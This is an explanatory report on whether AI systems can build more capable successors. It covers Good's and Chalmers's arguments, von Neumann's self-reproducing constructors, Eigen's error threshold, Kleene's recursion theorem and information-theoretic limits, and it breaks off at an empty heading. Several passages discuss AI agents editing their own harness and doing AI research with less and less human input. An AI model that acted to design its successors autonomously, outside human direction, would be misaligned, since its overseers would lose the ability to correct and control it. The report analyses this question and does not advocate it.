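# Can AI systems build successors more capable than themselves, and what limits them

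## The argument that AI could build better AI, and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make the next ones. For decades the idea was a thought experiment, because no program could do any noticeable part of an AI researcher's job. AI systems can now do part of that job. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company's Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the code it merges. But no system yet designs its own successor without people.

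The classic argument that AI could build far better AI comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

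The argument is very short and relies heavily on the word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later filled in the steps in *The Singularity*. He starts with a machine that people designed and that is better than people at designing machines. It can design something better than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning then applies to its product. This reasoning has a gap, because a better designer might only reach the same design sooner or with fewer resources. Chalmers closes the gap by assuming a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack.

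### Four premises

The proportionality thesis bundles together several claims that can fail separately. Pulled apart, and with one more that Good's phrase about the last invention requires, they are:

- Possibility: an AI system can produce a successor more capable than itself.
- Repetition: that successor can produce a better one in turn, and so on down the line.
- Pace: the gains do not dwindle to a stall.
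- Autonomy: the process needs no essential input from outside.

An AI system might build a successor that is better than itself at some task but cannot build a successor of its own. For example, a system that writes software might write a chess engine that beats it every time, but the engine cannot write software. Good avoids this problem by making design ability the capacity that improves. Chalmers generalises the argument and drops the word "intelligence". His version requires only some capacity that rises together with the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability is one candidate. Other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, will then improve only to the extent that they rise with that capacity.

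Each machine could build a better one even if the improvements keep shrinking. Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. This sequence of improvements never ends, but multiplied together (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on) they never raise intelligence more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, and supposes that somebody applies it to its own code. The first pass might gain 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more the gain is zero. The numbers are illustrative, but the gains stop because the faster version can make only the same kinds of improvement as the slower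 one.

AI progress can keep up its pace without being autonomous. A laboratory's models might write all the code for their successors, with each generation as large an advance as the last, while the company doubles its stock of chips every time. If the company stopped adding chips, the advances might shrink. For this reason, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and the computing power used to train models. Fully automating the research would not guarantee this. Progress could still slow down because ideas become harder to find or because some input runs short, so they reject Good's "unquestionably". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows an autonomous system to keep depending on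 human infrastructure, such as power stations, as long as whoever claims autonomy specifies how much people still do, and where.

The premises don't have to hold indefinitely, because, as Chalmers points out, a hundred or so sufficiently large steps would be enough to reach superintelligence. He also sets aside wars, bans and unwillingness, which might stop capable machines from building successors but don't affect whether they could.

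### Successor, capability and complexity

In this report, a successor is an AI system that another AI system designed, trained or modified, wholly or in large part. It may be a new model or a changed version of an existing one.

Capability means how well a system performs over a stated range of tasks with stated resources. The range matters because a change that helps with one kind of task may hurt another, so, as Yampolskiy notes, it is hard to say whether a new version of general-purpose software is an improvement. The scale of measurement also matters, because whether gains seem to be dwindling depends partly on the scale used. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

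A system's complexity is how much it takes to describe it, which is different from its capability. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, measures this exactly as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. If you record the results of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself will print it. The list is therefore about as complex as a string of its length can be, but it can't do anything. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a page of code can follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and pick a move that never gives up a win or a draw, so no successor will play better, however complex it is.

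Given the rules of chess and enough time, the same short program would also play perfect chess. It would take far too long on any real computer, which is why the definition of capability includes resources. Practical chess engines are much longer programs that play imperfectly but choose their moves within the time limit.

A theorem about whether a machine can build something more *complex* than itself does not settle whether it can build something more *capable*. Yampolskiy conflates the two when he asks what he calls the fundamental open problem of the field, whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". The claim that a more capable system must be more complex needs a separate argument.

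### Three things called self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks AI companies what the "self" in self-improvement is. The question is fair because the term covers at least three different arrangements.

A system can try to improve itself by editing its own code. With today's language models, the easiest part to edit is the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent that can act. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats changes to the harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because the agent can open and alter these files like any others. A system can edit itself without becoming more capable, as some computer viruses do when they constantly rewrite their code just to escape detection.

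A model can also help to train a new model by writing training examples, selecting them or grading the new model's answers. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that this already happens through models that reason at length before they answer. Any improvement is in the new model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while the old model stays the same.

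The remaining arrangement is a research organisation whose work AI increasingly does. People, models, experiments and chips together produce the next model, and no single component has to improve itself. Anthropic describes its own work this way, with models carrying out experiments while people still choose most of the goals, but it reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs its successor autonomously. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where it covers cases in which people do almost all of the work, cases in which AI does all of it, and even cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out.

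Good's argument is about machines that design other machines, so it does not depend on self-editing. He expected people and machines to work in a close, "symbiotic" relationship until the first ultraintelligent machine arrived. Self-editing appears in the 1965 paper only as a fallback, when Good recalls a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replies that the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. The research organisation, which trains new models as part of its work, is the arrangement closest to Good's argument. But his full conclusion requires the human share of the work to become dispensable, and a laboratory in which people still supply the judgement has not reached that point, however fast it works.

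In all three arrangements, the argument requires gains to increase the ability to make further gains. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this requirement to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and used it to mean improving a system's capacity to improve, not merely its performance on tasks. Good (1959) described an earlier version in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said an organisation learns when it modifies its procedure in the light of experience and tends to improve it, and called it "learning of type II" when the organisation improves how it makes those modifications.

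The same lecture raised the question of how a machine can recognise that it has improved, which remains a difficulty. In this report, a closed loop is one in which the data, the targets and the judgements all come from the system itself. An outside check is a test of a candidate that does not depend on the system's own judgement, such as a proof checker, the result of a game or an experiment. Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" more loosely, for any process in which no person reviews the changes. A model that trains unattended against a proof checker is in a closed loop by their definition but not by the one used here, because the checker will reject a bad proof however confident the model is. Some of the limits in later sections apply only to loops that are closed in this stricter sense.

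### Three bodies of evidence

The theory of self-reproducing machines began in the late 1940s with the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked whether a machine could build another at least as complicated as itself. He believed that it could if it was above some critical size. His work bears on whether machines can build such successors and whether the process can repeat. But its results concern complexity, so applying them to capability requires a further argument.

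Information theory measures how much a receiver can learn from a message or any other object, and how much of that information remains after processing. Computability theory identifies what no program can do, however large or fast it is. These two fields provide the most exact results in this discussion. They bear most directly on autonomy, because they limit what a system can get from material it already has, and on possibility when a better successor would need information that its maker lacks.

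In artificial life experiments, researchers build software worlds in which programs copy themselves with small variations and compete, often for memory or processor time, and then leave the worlds to run. Most have produced a burst of novelty followed by a plateau, a stretch in which some measured quantity stops rising although the process continues. These results are evidence about the pace of improvement, and perhaps the nearest thing to a long record of improvement without a designer. How well they apply to AI research is open to dispute. Good contrasted natural evolution, which he called "extremely wasteful and blind", with artificial selection under intelligent control, and an AI system doing research would presumably have some idea of what it was changing.

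### How strong a limit can be

An impossibility is a limit that applies to every system. For example, Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. This limit applies to people as well as to AI successors, so it gives no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

A distant ceiling is a limit that no system can pass, set far above the level of present systems. Finite energy and the speed of light put such ceilings on computation. Chalmers accepts that they would prevent an intelligence explosion from continuing to infinity, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

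A slowdown makes each further gain harder to achieve without setting a maximum level of capability. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad gives an example. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Progress continued, but each gain took a larger increase in hardware than the last. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes another kind of slowdown. If people must still do a tenth of a job at their old speed, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, however fast machines do the rest. This limits the speed of research but leaves open how far it eventually gets.

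An observed regularity describes only what has happened so far. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states, under a heading about sixty years without empirical validation, that no architecture has shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". But for nearly all of those sixty years, no machine could do AI research, so the record is weak evidence about what happens once machines can.

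Writers often present a limit as stronger than it is. *Humanity in the Age of AI* treats the regularity it describes as if it settled the hypothesis. Yampolskiy lists physical ceilings, unsolvable problems and games with a known perfect strategy together as arguments against recursively self-improving software, although he says the physical ceilings are far away, and perfect play at draughts limits progress only at draughts. Salvaggio compares a sealed recursive system to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, then cites a study in which AI agents working on questions from unpublished research papers failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. The comparison applies to a closed loop and the study to the models of 2026, so neither establishes a limit on research that runs experiments and learns from them. Salvaggio does anticipate the reply that only existing models have failed.

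Progress can stall well below any ceiling, so enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they assume that a distant ceiling means continued growth. In the sequence where gains shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and so on, total improvement levels off at 21 per cent with no ceiling nearby. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually flatten growth into an S-curve, as they typically do in finite systems, but say that nobody knows where the flattening begins for AI research. Even if a plateau were certain, it could be very high, because Ord points out that the curve might climb many orders of magnitude before it flattens.

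## Can a machine build a machine more complex than itself?

A lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper von Neumann read at a symposium in September 1948, sets out an argument that every maker must be more complicated than its products. If machine A can build machine B, then A must in some way contain a complete description of B, as well as the equipment that interprets the description and does the building. A would therefore have everything that B has and more, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before. If that were a law, no AI system could build a successor more complex than itself, and a line of improving systems would have to gain capability while losing complexity.

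Living things appear to break the law that a machine can build only machines less complex than itself. Organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and some lineages have evolved to be far more complex. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which includes lectures he gave in December 1949, von Neumann remarked that both views seem obvious when you think about the right examples, although they contradict each other. He concluded that the law holds only below a critical size. Above that size, a machine can build others that are equally complex or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

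He didn't know the critical size, but he guessed that it was in the millions of parts for a machine built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. He also had no definition of the quantity that was supposed to grow. He called it "complication" and described it as "the potentiality to do things", which is closer to capability than to Kolmogorov complexity. When he needed a measure, he counted parts, which he called the crudest possible standard.

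### A constructor and its tape

Von Neumann answered the old intuition with a design for an imagined machine that floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of parts. The version he described to friends in June 1948 had eight kinds of part. Four handled signals, and the others were a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device that welds parts together and a device that cuts them apart. He left fuel and energy for later. The machine catches parts as they drift past and assembles them by following a chain of parts that works like a punched tape.

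Barry McMullin, an artificial life researcher at Dublin City University, re-examined the theory in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2000, and his notation makes the design easier to follow. Call the general constructor u0, and write d(m) for a tape that describes some machine m. Given any such tape, the constructor does two things:

1. It decodes the tape, treating the symbols as instructions, and builds m.
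2. It copies the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to m.

So u0 with the tape d(m) produces m with the tape d(m). In von Neumann's own account, u0 consists of a builder, a copier and a controller that switches them on at the right times and then releases the product.

Von Neumann pointed out that none of this contradicts the old intuition yet. The constructor can build machines larger than itself, but only if somebody supplies a tape at least as complex as the machine it describes. The copier adds no complexity either, because two copies of a text are no more complex than one.

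Now let m be u0. The constructor with the tape d(u0) produces another constructor with the tape d(u0), a complete copy of the original. The tape describes only the constructor, which is built from that description, and the copier duplicates the tape for the offspring. The tape therefore doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. The argument isn't circular, because von Neumann specified the constructor completely before he introduced a tape that describes it. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, compares the arrangement to an enormously complex Lego kit that can read and copy its own manual, which is also made of Lego.

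Von Neumann thought a machine could copy an object by inspecting it directly, without a tape, but that this would be awkward. The object's parts connect in every direction, so the copier would struggle to keep track of which ones it had already recorded, whereas a tape has a beginning and an end. Living cells also both translate and copy their genes, and von Neumann arrived at the idea before biologists had worked out how cells do it. However, *Who Needs Genomes?*, by McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, treats the specific benefits of this architecture as an open question.

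The next step contradicts the old intuition. A constructor with additional machinery m, given a tape that describes the whole machine, d(u0 + m), will reproduce with m included. If something alters the tape's section about m so that it describes a more complex m′, the parent still has the old m, but it builds an offspring with m′ and gives it a copy of the altered tape. The offspring is more complex than its parent and reproduces just as well, because the section about u0 has not changed.

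### A small example

Suppose the constructor has 1,000 parts, and the additional machinery is an adding machine with 10 parts for each digit it can handle. The tape lists the steps for building the constructor and ends with "attach a digit unit, 4 times". Not counting the tape, the parent has 1,040 parts, and so do its offspring. Then an accident changes the 4 on the parent's tape to an 8. The parent can still add only four-digit numbers, but it now builds offspring with 1,080 parts that add eight-digit numbers, and they copy the 8 onto their own offspring's tapes.

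The same accident could have turned the 4 into a 2, making the offspring simpler, and it would have passed on that change just as reliably. An accident in the steps for building the copier would probably make the offspring sterile. Damage to the parent's constructor, rather than its tape, would usually keep the parent from reproducing properly. Von Neumann therefore expected most random changes to be lethal and a few to be ones that offspring could inherit.

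The example also shows that the answer depends on how complexity is measured. The offspring has 40 more parts and can do harder sums, so it is more complex by von Neumann's crude standard, and more capable. But its Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same as its parent's, because their tapes are the same length and differ in only one symbol. A large increase would require a lot of new content on the tape, such as the plan of a machine that does algebra. The constructor could follow such a plan, but it cannot write one.

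### Why self-reproduction is not enough

Self-reproduction became the famous part of this work, and for decades many researchers treated it as the problem von Neumann had set out to solve. Self-reproduction alone is far too easy. A growing crystal, for example, makes more crystal. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's manuscripts, gave the even simpler example of a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a cell turns on if any of its neighbours is on. A single cell that is on then "reproduces" into the cells around it, although the copying comes entirely from the rules of the grid.

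Burks suggested excluding such cases by requiring a self-reproducing machine to also be a universal computer, one that can run any program. In 1973 the computer scientist Gabor Herman showed that a trivial reproducer can still meet this requirement, because the rules of the grid can supply the computing as well as the copying.

Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, objected to the requirement that a self-reproducing machine be able to construct any machine at all. Nobody has shown that any living organism can do this, so the requirement would exclude all of them. He proposed instead that the structure should direct its own copying and should use its stored information in both of von Neumann's ways, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. He then built a structure that meets both conditions, a square loop of fewer than a hundred cells with eight signals travelling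 round it. Six signals each extend an arm by one cell, and the other two make it turn left. After four circuits the arm has closed into a square, forming a second loop. The program describes only one side and one corner, since the loop repeats it four times. Von Neumann's detailed grid design needed about 200,000 cells for a machine and its tape, according to Taylor and Dorin, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

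Langton was right that self-reproduction doesn't require a universal constructor. But he made his loop small by removing the feature that allows offspring to become more complex. The loop's signals contain just enough instructions to make another loop, with no room for the plan of any other machine.

### Paths that nothing has to follow

On McMullin's reading, von Neumann was mainly asking how machines could become more complex from one generation to the next, and self-reproduction was only part of the answer. Any machine that consists of u0, some additional machinery and its own tape can reproduce, however complex the additional machinery is. Small changes to the tape lead from one such machine to another. So there are paths from simple machines to machines of any complexity along which every generation can reproduce.

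This disproves the old intuition as a general law, so it supports the premises of possibility and repetition, at least for complexity. But it proves only that the paths exist, not that any machine will follow them. More complex offspring take more parts and probably more time to build, so they may well lose out to simpler ones. In Tierra, a software world of self-copying programs from around 1990, some of the most successful descendants were much shorter than their ancestor.

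In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann listed five questions about automata. The last was whether machines that build machines can progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less efficient to more efficient ones. He promised positive answers to the questions about construction and self-reproduction, but said the last question first needed a less ambiguous statement, including a definition of "efficiency". He seems to have stopped work on the manuscript in 1953, four years before he died.

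This kind of growth also differs from recursive self-improvement, because the constructor in von Neumann's scheme never gets any better. It can already build anything that a tape can describe, and only the additional machinery changes. Taylor and Dorin quote the physicist Freeman Dyson, who saw this as the great strength of the design, because evolution can extend the genetic instructions without redesigning the basic biochemistry. For AI research, however, construction in this sense is the easy part, because a computer will run any neural network whose weights somebody supplies, just as u0 will build any machine whose tape somebody supplies. The difficulty is finding weights that make the network more capable, and von Neumann's theorem doesn't help with that.

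### Eigen's error threshold

Von Neumann's critical size is a minimum, but in 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen found that any description inherited through imperfect copying also has a maximum length. Beyond that length, errors build up faster than selection can remove them, and the population loses the information.

In the simplest model, one best sequence of L symbols competes with its mutants. Each symbol has a probability u of being wrong in any copy, and the best sequence reproduces s times as fast as the mutants. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u) multiplied by itself L times, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. The best sequence survives only if its faster reproduction makes up for the copies it spoils, so s × e^(−uL) must be greater than 1. Rearranging gives the threshold:

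L < ln(s) / u

If s = 10 and u = 0.0001, or one error in ten thousand symbols, the longest sustainable description is about 23,000 symbols, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the tenfold advantage. At 46,000 symbols only one copy in a hundred is perfect, and the sequence disappears. A stronger advantage doesn't help much, because the limit grows only with its logarithm. Raising s from 10 to 100 doubles the limit, while making the copying ten times as accurate multiplies it by ten.

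Eigen was interested in the origin of life, where the limit seemed very tight. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* explains that an error rate of 1 per cent, already optimistic for early molecules, would limit a sequence to about 100 nucleotides, enough to encode only 33 amino acids. More accurate copying would require better molecular machinery, but encoding that machinery would require a longer sequence, which would itself need more accurate copying. This problem is now known as Eigen's paradox.

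The simple formula assumes that all mutants are equally bad and that no mutation reverses an earlier one. Many real mutations do no harm, which raises the limit. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a more general formula that includes the share of neutral mutations. If half of all mutations are neutral, the limit in the worked example roughly doubles to 46,000. The limit becomes infinite only if every mutation is neutral, in which case the sequence contains no information worth preserving.

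Digital error correction greatly increases the length of description that a machine can sustain. Suppose the symbols are binary and the machine stores three copies of each. Each time it copies the description, it takes a majority vote on each symbol and writes three fresh copies of the winner. A symbol now goes wrong only if at least two of its three copies do, which has a probability of about 3u², or 3 in 100 million. If the voting is reliable, the longest sustainable description rises from 23,000 symbols to about 77 million, while storage only triples. With seven copies of each symbol, it is over 600 trillion. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights occupies 16 trillion bits, so seven copies would be enough to protect it, and engineers have much more efficient methods.

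Eigen's threshold therefore sets a limit for any given error rate, but for digital systems the limit is so high that it hardly matters. AI systems don't face Eigen's paradox either, because people built computers with error correction long before there were language models to copy.

However, error correction only protects the copying. If an AI system makes a bad change to its successor's code, the computer will copy that change as accurately as the rest. Error correction also removes the accidental changes that von Neumann's machines depended on for new designs, so any improvement has to come from deliberate changes.

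### A proposed threshold for language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that von Neumann's critical size has a modern counterpart. They observe that when language models try to improve themselves, the gains usually stop after a few rounds. They conjecture that a system can keep improving only if it has an adequate description of itself and can use it to simulate its own operation. They call this ability introspection, by which they mean a kind of computation that doesn't imply consciousness. Below the threshold, errors accumulate and progress stalls, while above it each round can bring a real gain.

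Their mathematics rests on a theorem that the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Take any procedure f that accepts the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that there is some program e that does exactly what the program f(e) does. For example, let f turn any text x into a program that prints x. Then there must be a program e that prints e, its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine, and it is possible to write one in English:

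Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction reproduces it in full. The words in quotation marks are used in two ways, as von Neumann's tape is. In practice, the theorem means that a programmer can always write a program as though it had access to its own source code. Moss proves the theorem in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs* with explicit programs for a very simple kind of computer.

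Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to obtain a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a modified version of its own text, which then does the same. The step limit ensures that the procedure finishes even when it receives a program that runs for ever. Read literally, their equation describes a program that behaves the same before and after the modification. This slip is easy to repair by having f return a program that prints the modified text, as in the quine. But Kleene's theorem does not ensure that a modification is an improvement, since it equally guarantees a program that deletes every tenth line of itself.

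They also prove that a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program. The proof uses brute force, in which the program counts through every possible string of symbols, with an evaluator that accepts everything, until it reaches the desired text. Reaching a particular text of 1,000 bits this way could take more than 10^300 steps. So the theorem shows that every program is reachable in principle, much as von Neumann showed that paths to greater complexity exist, but neither result shows whether a system would find the good paths.

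The case for a threshold depends on a theorem in the other direction, which is meant to show that a self-description is necessary. It has three main premises:

- Self-containment: the system gets no part of its own source code from outside.
- Directedness: the system itself works out each modification, although it may use outside information such as a reward.
- Completeness: the system can write any content into any region of its own source, leave the rest unchanged, and keep this ability afterwards.

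They argue from these that a system that can make any edit must have a complete description of itself, because it can also make the empty edit, which changes nothing and requires it to output its entire source correctly. A finite text can't contain a full literal copy of itself as a smaller part, so the description must be in a form that some other part of the system expands. This is the constructor and tape arrangement again.

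The argument depends mostly on the completeness premise, which is very strong. A system could improve a great deal without being able to rewrite every part of itself. The step about the empty edit also assumes that the system has to output a whole new text each time, but an AI agent can change one line of a file without reading or rewriting the others. Self-containment fails for many real systems too, because an agent working in a laboratory's code repository can open its own files. Zhang and colleagues regard that as dependence on external scaffolding, but it is a much weaker dependence than needing people to choose the goals or judge the results.

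The paper does not claim that the theorem guarantees better performance, or that it alone shows where current language models stand. To assess current models, the paper reviews experiments, and the evidence is mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had learned from examples of that behaviour, which suggests the first had some inside knowledge of itself. Another study, which covered 21 models, found no such advantage. The paper also notes that there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text a model can take in at once. It concludes that today's models have only fragments of introspection.

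### Knowing the method may be enough

A more basic objection is that the builder of a better AI system may not need a description of itself. To train a successor from scratch, it needs a working training method, data, chips and a way to test the result. It doesn't need to know its own weights, and training finds the successor's. People already build AI systems this way without a description of their own brains. Similarly, von Neumann suspected in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that a gene, unlike his tape, holds only "general pointers, general cues" rather than a complete description of the organism. He considered this simplification very important.

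Zhang and colleagues' possible reply is that the self-description must cover whatever unit is being improved, but need not list every weight. But if that unit is the whole training process, the threshold is easy to pass, because the description is mainly training code, which current AI agents can already read and edit. If the unit is a single model that rewrites its own weights, the threshold may be a serious obstacle, but only for that route to a better successor.

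Self-knowledge could still be useful. A system that could predict the effect of a change to its own design would need to run fewer experiments, so a poor self-model might well make research slower and more expensive, though not impossible.

The training method describes only part of the successor, though. A few megabytes of code can produce terabytes of weights, but most of the information in those weights comes from the training data. An AI system that builds its successor without outside help has to get that data from somewhere.

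## What information theory forbids, and what it does not

An AI system that builds its successor alone can train it only on what the system already has or can work out. If neither the system nor its data contains yesterday's rainfall in Lima, the successor will not know it, however well the system designs it. Some writers use this point to argue against recursive self-improvement in general. They say that no system can build a more capable successor, because the successor would need information that the system does not have and so cannot supply.

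The post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies to an explicit version of the argument, which a Twitter user had set out roughly as follows:

- Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
- Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.
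- A more intelligent program captures more of the world, so its complexity must be higher.
- No program can output a program more complex than itself.

The argument that no program can output a more intelligent one depends on two claims. The first, that a program cannot output something more complex than itself, is close to a theorem. The second, that more intelligence needs more complexity, is much weaker.

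### Processing data adds nothing about its source

Information theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. The mutual information between two quantities, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X. If X is a fair coin toss, I(X;Y) is 1 bit when Y is an accurate report of the toss and zero when Y is unrelated to it.

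Now suppose that a program computes Z from Y and has no other access to X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

so Z cannot reveal more about X than Y already did. For example, suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely strains of a disease, which makes three bits of uncertainty, and a test shows only whether the strain belongs to the first four or the last four. The result carries one bit. A model could write a million case reports based on that result, and a successor could train on all of them, but the successor would still have only one bit about the strain.

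The inequality covers everything the system has, including its background knowledge. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) puts the observations and the background together on the right-hand side. If the system also has the patient's travel records, it may be able to combine them with the test and identify the strain exactly. So the inequality allows a system to reach conclusions that no single source contains. For both AI systems and people, it rules out conclusions about X that all their sources together leave open.

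### A bound on what a program can output

The data-processing inequality is about probabilities and averages. A similar limit applies to individual objects such as a particular program. Take a deterministic program p that is |p| bits long, and stop it after t steps. Whatever it has produced by then has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most

|p| + K(t) + c

where K(t) is the complexity of the number t and c is a constant. The proof is short. To reproduce the output, write a program that contains p and t, runs p for t steps and prints the result. The constant is the length of the instructions for doing this, which are the same for every p and t. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, give the bound for any system that has a computable rule and a fixed starting state.

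Suppose the program is a million bits long and runs for about 10^30 steps, which would take about 32,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. A typical number of that size has 100 binary digits. The shortest program must also mark where the number ends, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe a simple code that does this with 15 more bits. The output's complexity is therefore at most 1,000,115 bits plus the constant, so the 10^30 steps raise the limit by about 0.01 per cent.

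Strictly speaking, then, a program can output something more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc gave an example in a 2008 mailing-list discussion quoted in *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008). A machine builds a copy of itself and adds one to the model number stored in the copy's memory. Every machine in the resulting line is different, and only finitely many machines have a complexity at or below any given level, so at some point a machine in the line must build one more complex than itself. But the growth is extremely slow, because the model number would have to reach about 2^100 before it added 100 bits.

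### Mahoney's logarithmic bound

De Blanc was replying to another member of the list, who had assumed that no machine can output one more complex than itself. Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, had opened the discussion. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) wanted a mathematical model of agents that improve themselves without outside information on how to do it and without an outside test that selects among random changes. He later proposed such a model, which Yampolskiy summarises.

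In Mahoney's model, a goal is a function that scores a program's output. One program improves on another if it never scores lower when both run for the same time, and scores higher for at least one running time. A program P1 is recursively self-improving if it outputs a program P2 that improves on it, P2 outputs a P3 that improves on P2, and so on forever.

Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program, Pn, grows no faster than the logarithm of n. P1 and the number n are enough to reproduce Pn, because anyone can run P1 to get P2, run P2 to get P3, and so on until Pn. The complexity of P1 is fixed, so only the description of n gets longer. One million has 20 binary digits, so a million generations of improvement add at most 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. Yampolskiy infers that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

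The inference holds for knowledge of the outside world, since the model allows no outside information after the start. It fails for performance, because the score can rise without limit while the program's description hardly changes. Suppose the goal is to output as large a number as possible, and Pn counts upwards in steps of n. Each program beats the one before it, though they differ only in the value of n.

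Nobody would call counting faster an intelligence explosion, which exposes a weakness in Mahoney's definitions. Soon after circulating his draft, he conceded in a message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) that they did not distinguish self-improvement from an ordinary program whose output improves with more running time. The logarithmic bound is therefore a sound theorem about descriptions but a poor guide to how capable a line of successors could become.

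### Random bits are not knowledge

These bounds apply to deterministic programs. A system with a source of true randomness can make its successor arbitrarily complex, for example by filling the successor's memory with the results of coin tosses. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this to swallowing "a bucket of random bits". The added complexity gives the successor no new information about anything except the coin tosses.

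The Soviet-born computer scientist Leonid Levin made the point exact. Levin (1974), in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)*, worked with a form of mutual information that applies to individual strings of symbols:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

The mutual information I(x:y) is the number of bits saved by describing x and y together instead of separately. For two copies of the same book, it is nearly the complexity of the whole book. For two unrelated lists of coin tosses, it is almost always close to zero. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) states that if an algorithm A turns x into A(x), then I(A(x):y) is at most I(x:y) plus a constant that depends on A. The constant has to depend on A because A itself might contain y.

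Randomness does not get around this limit. A review of *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* explains Levin's theorem that the chance of random bits adding b or more bits of information about a given sequence is at most a constant times 2^(−b). Ignoring the constant, the chance is at most about one in a million for a gain of 20 bits and one in 10^30 for a gain of 100 bits. A system can still make progress by guessing if it can test each guess, but then the test supplies the information about which guess was right.

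*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) uses cream poured into coffee to show that Kolmogorov complexity is high for noise. The exact positions of the particles take the most bits to describe once the liquids have mixed completely and the cup looks uniform. The interesting tendrils of cream appear earlier. Any measure of what a successor has learned would have to give a low value to both a blank page and a page of random characters.

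### A better predictor can be simpler

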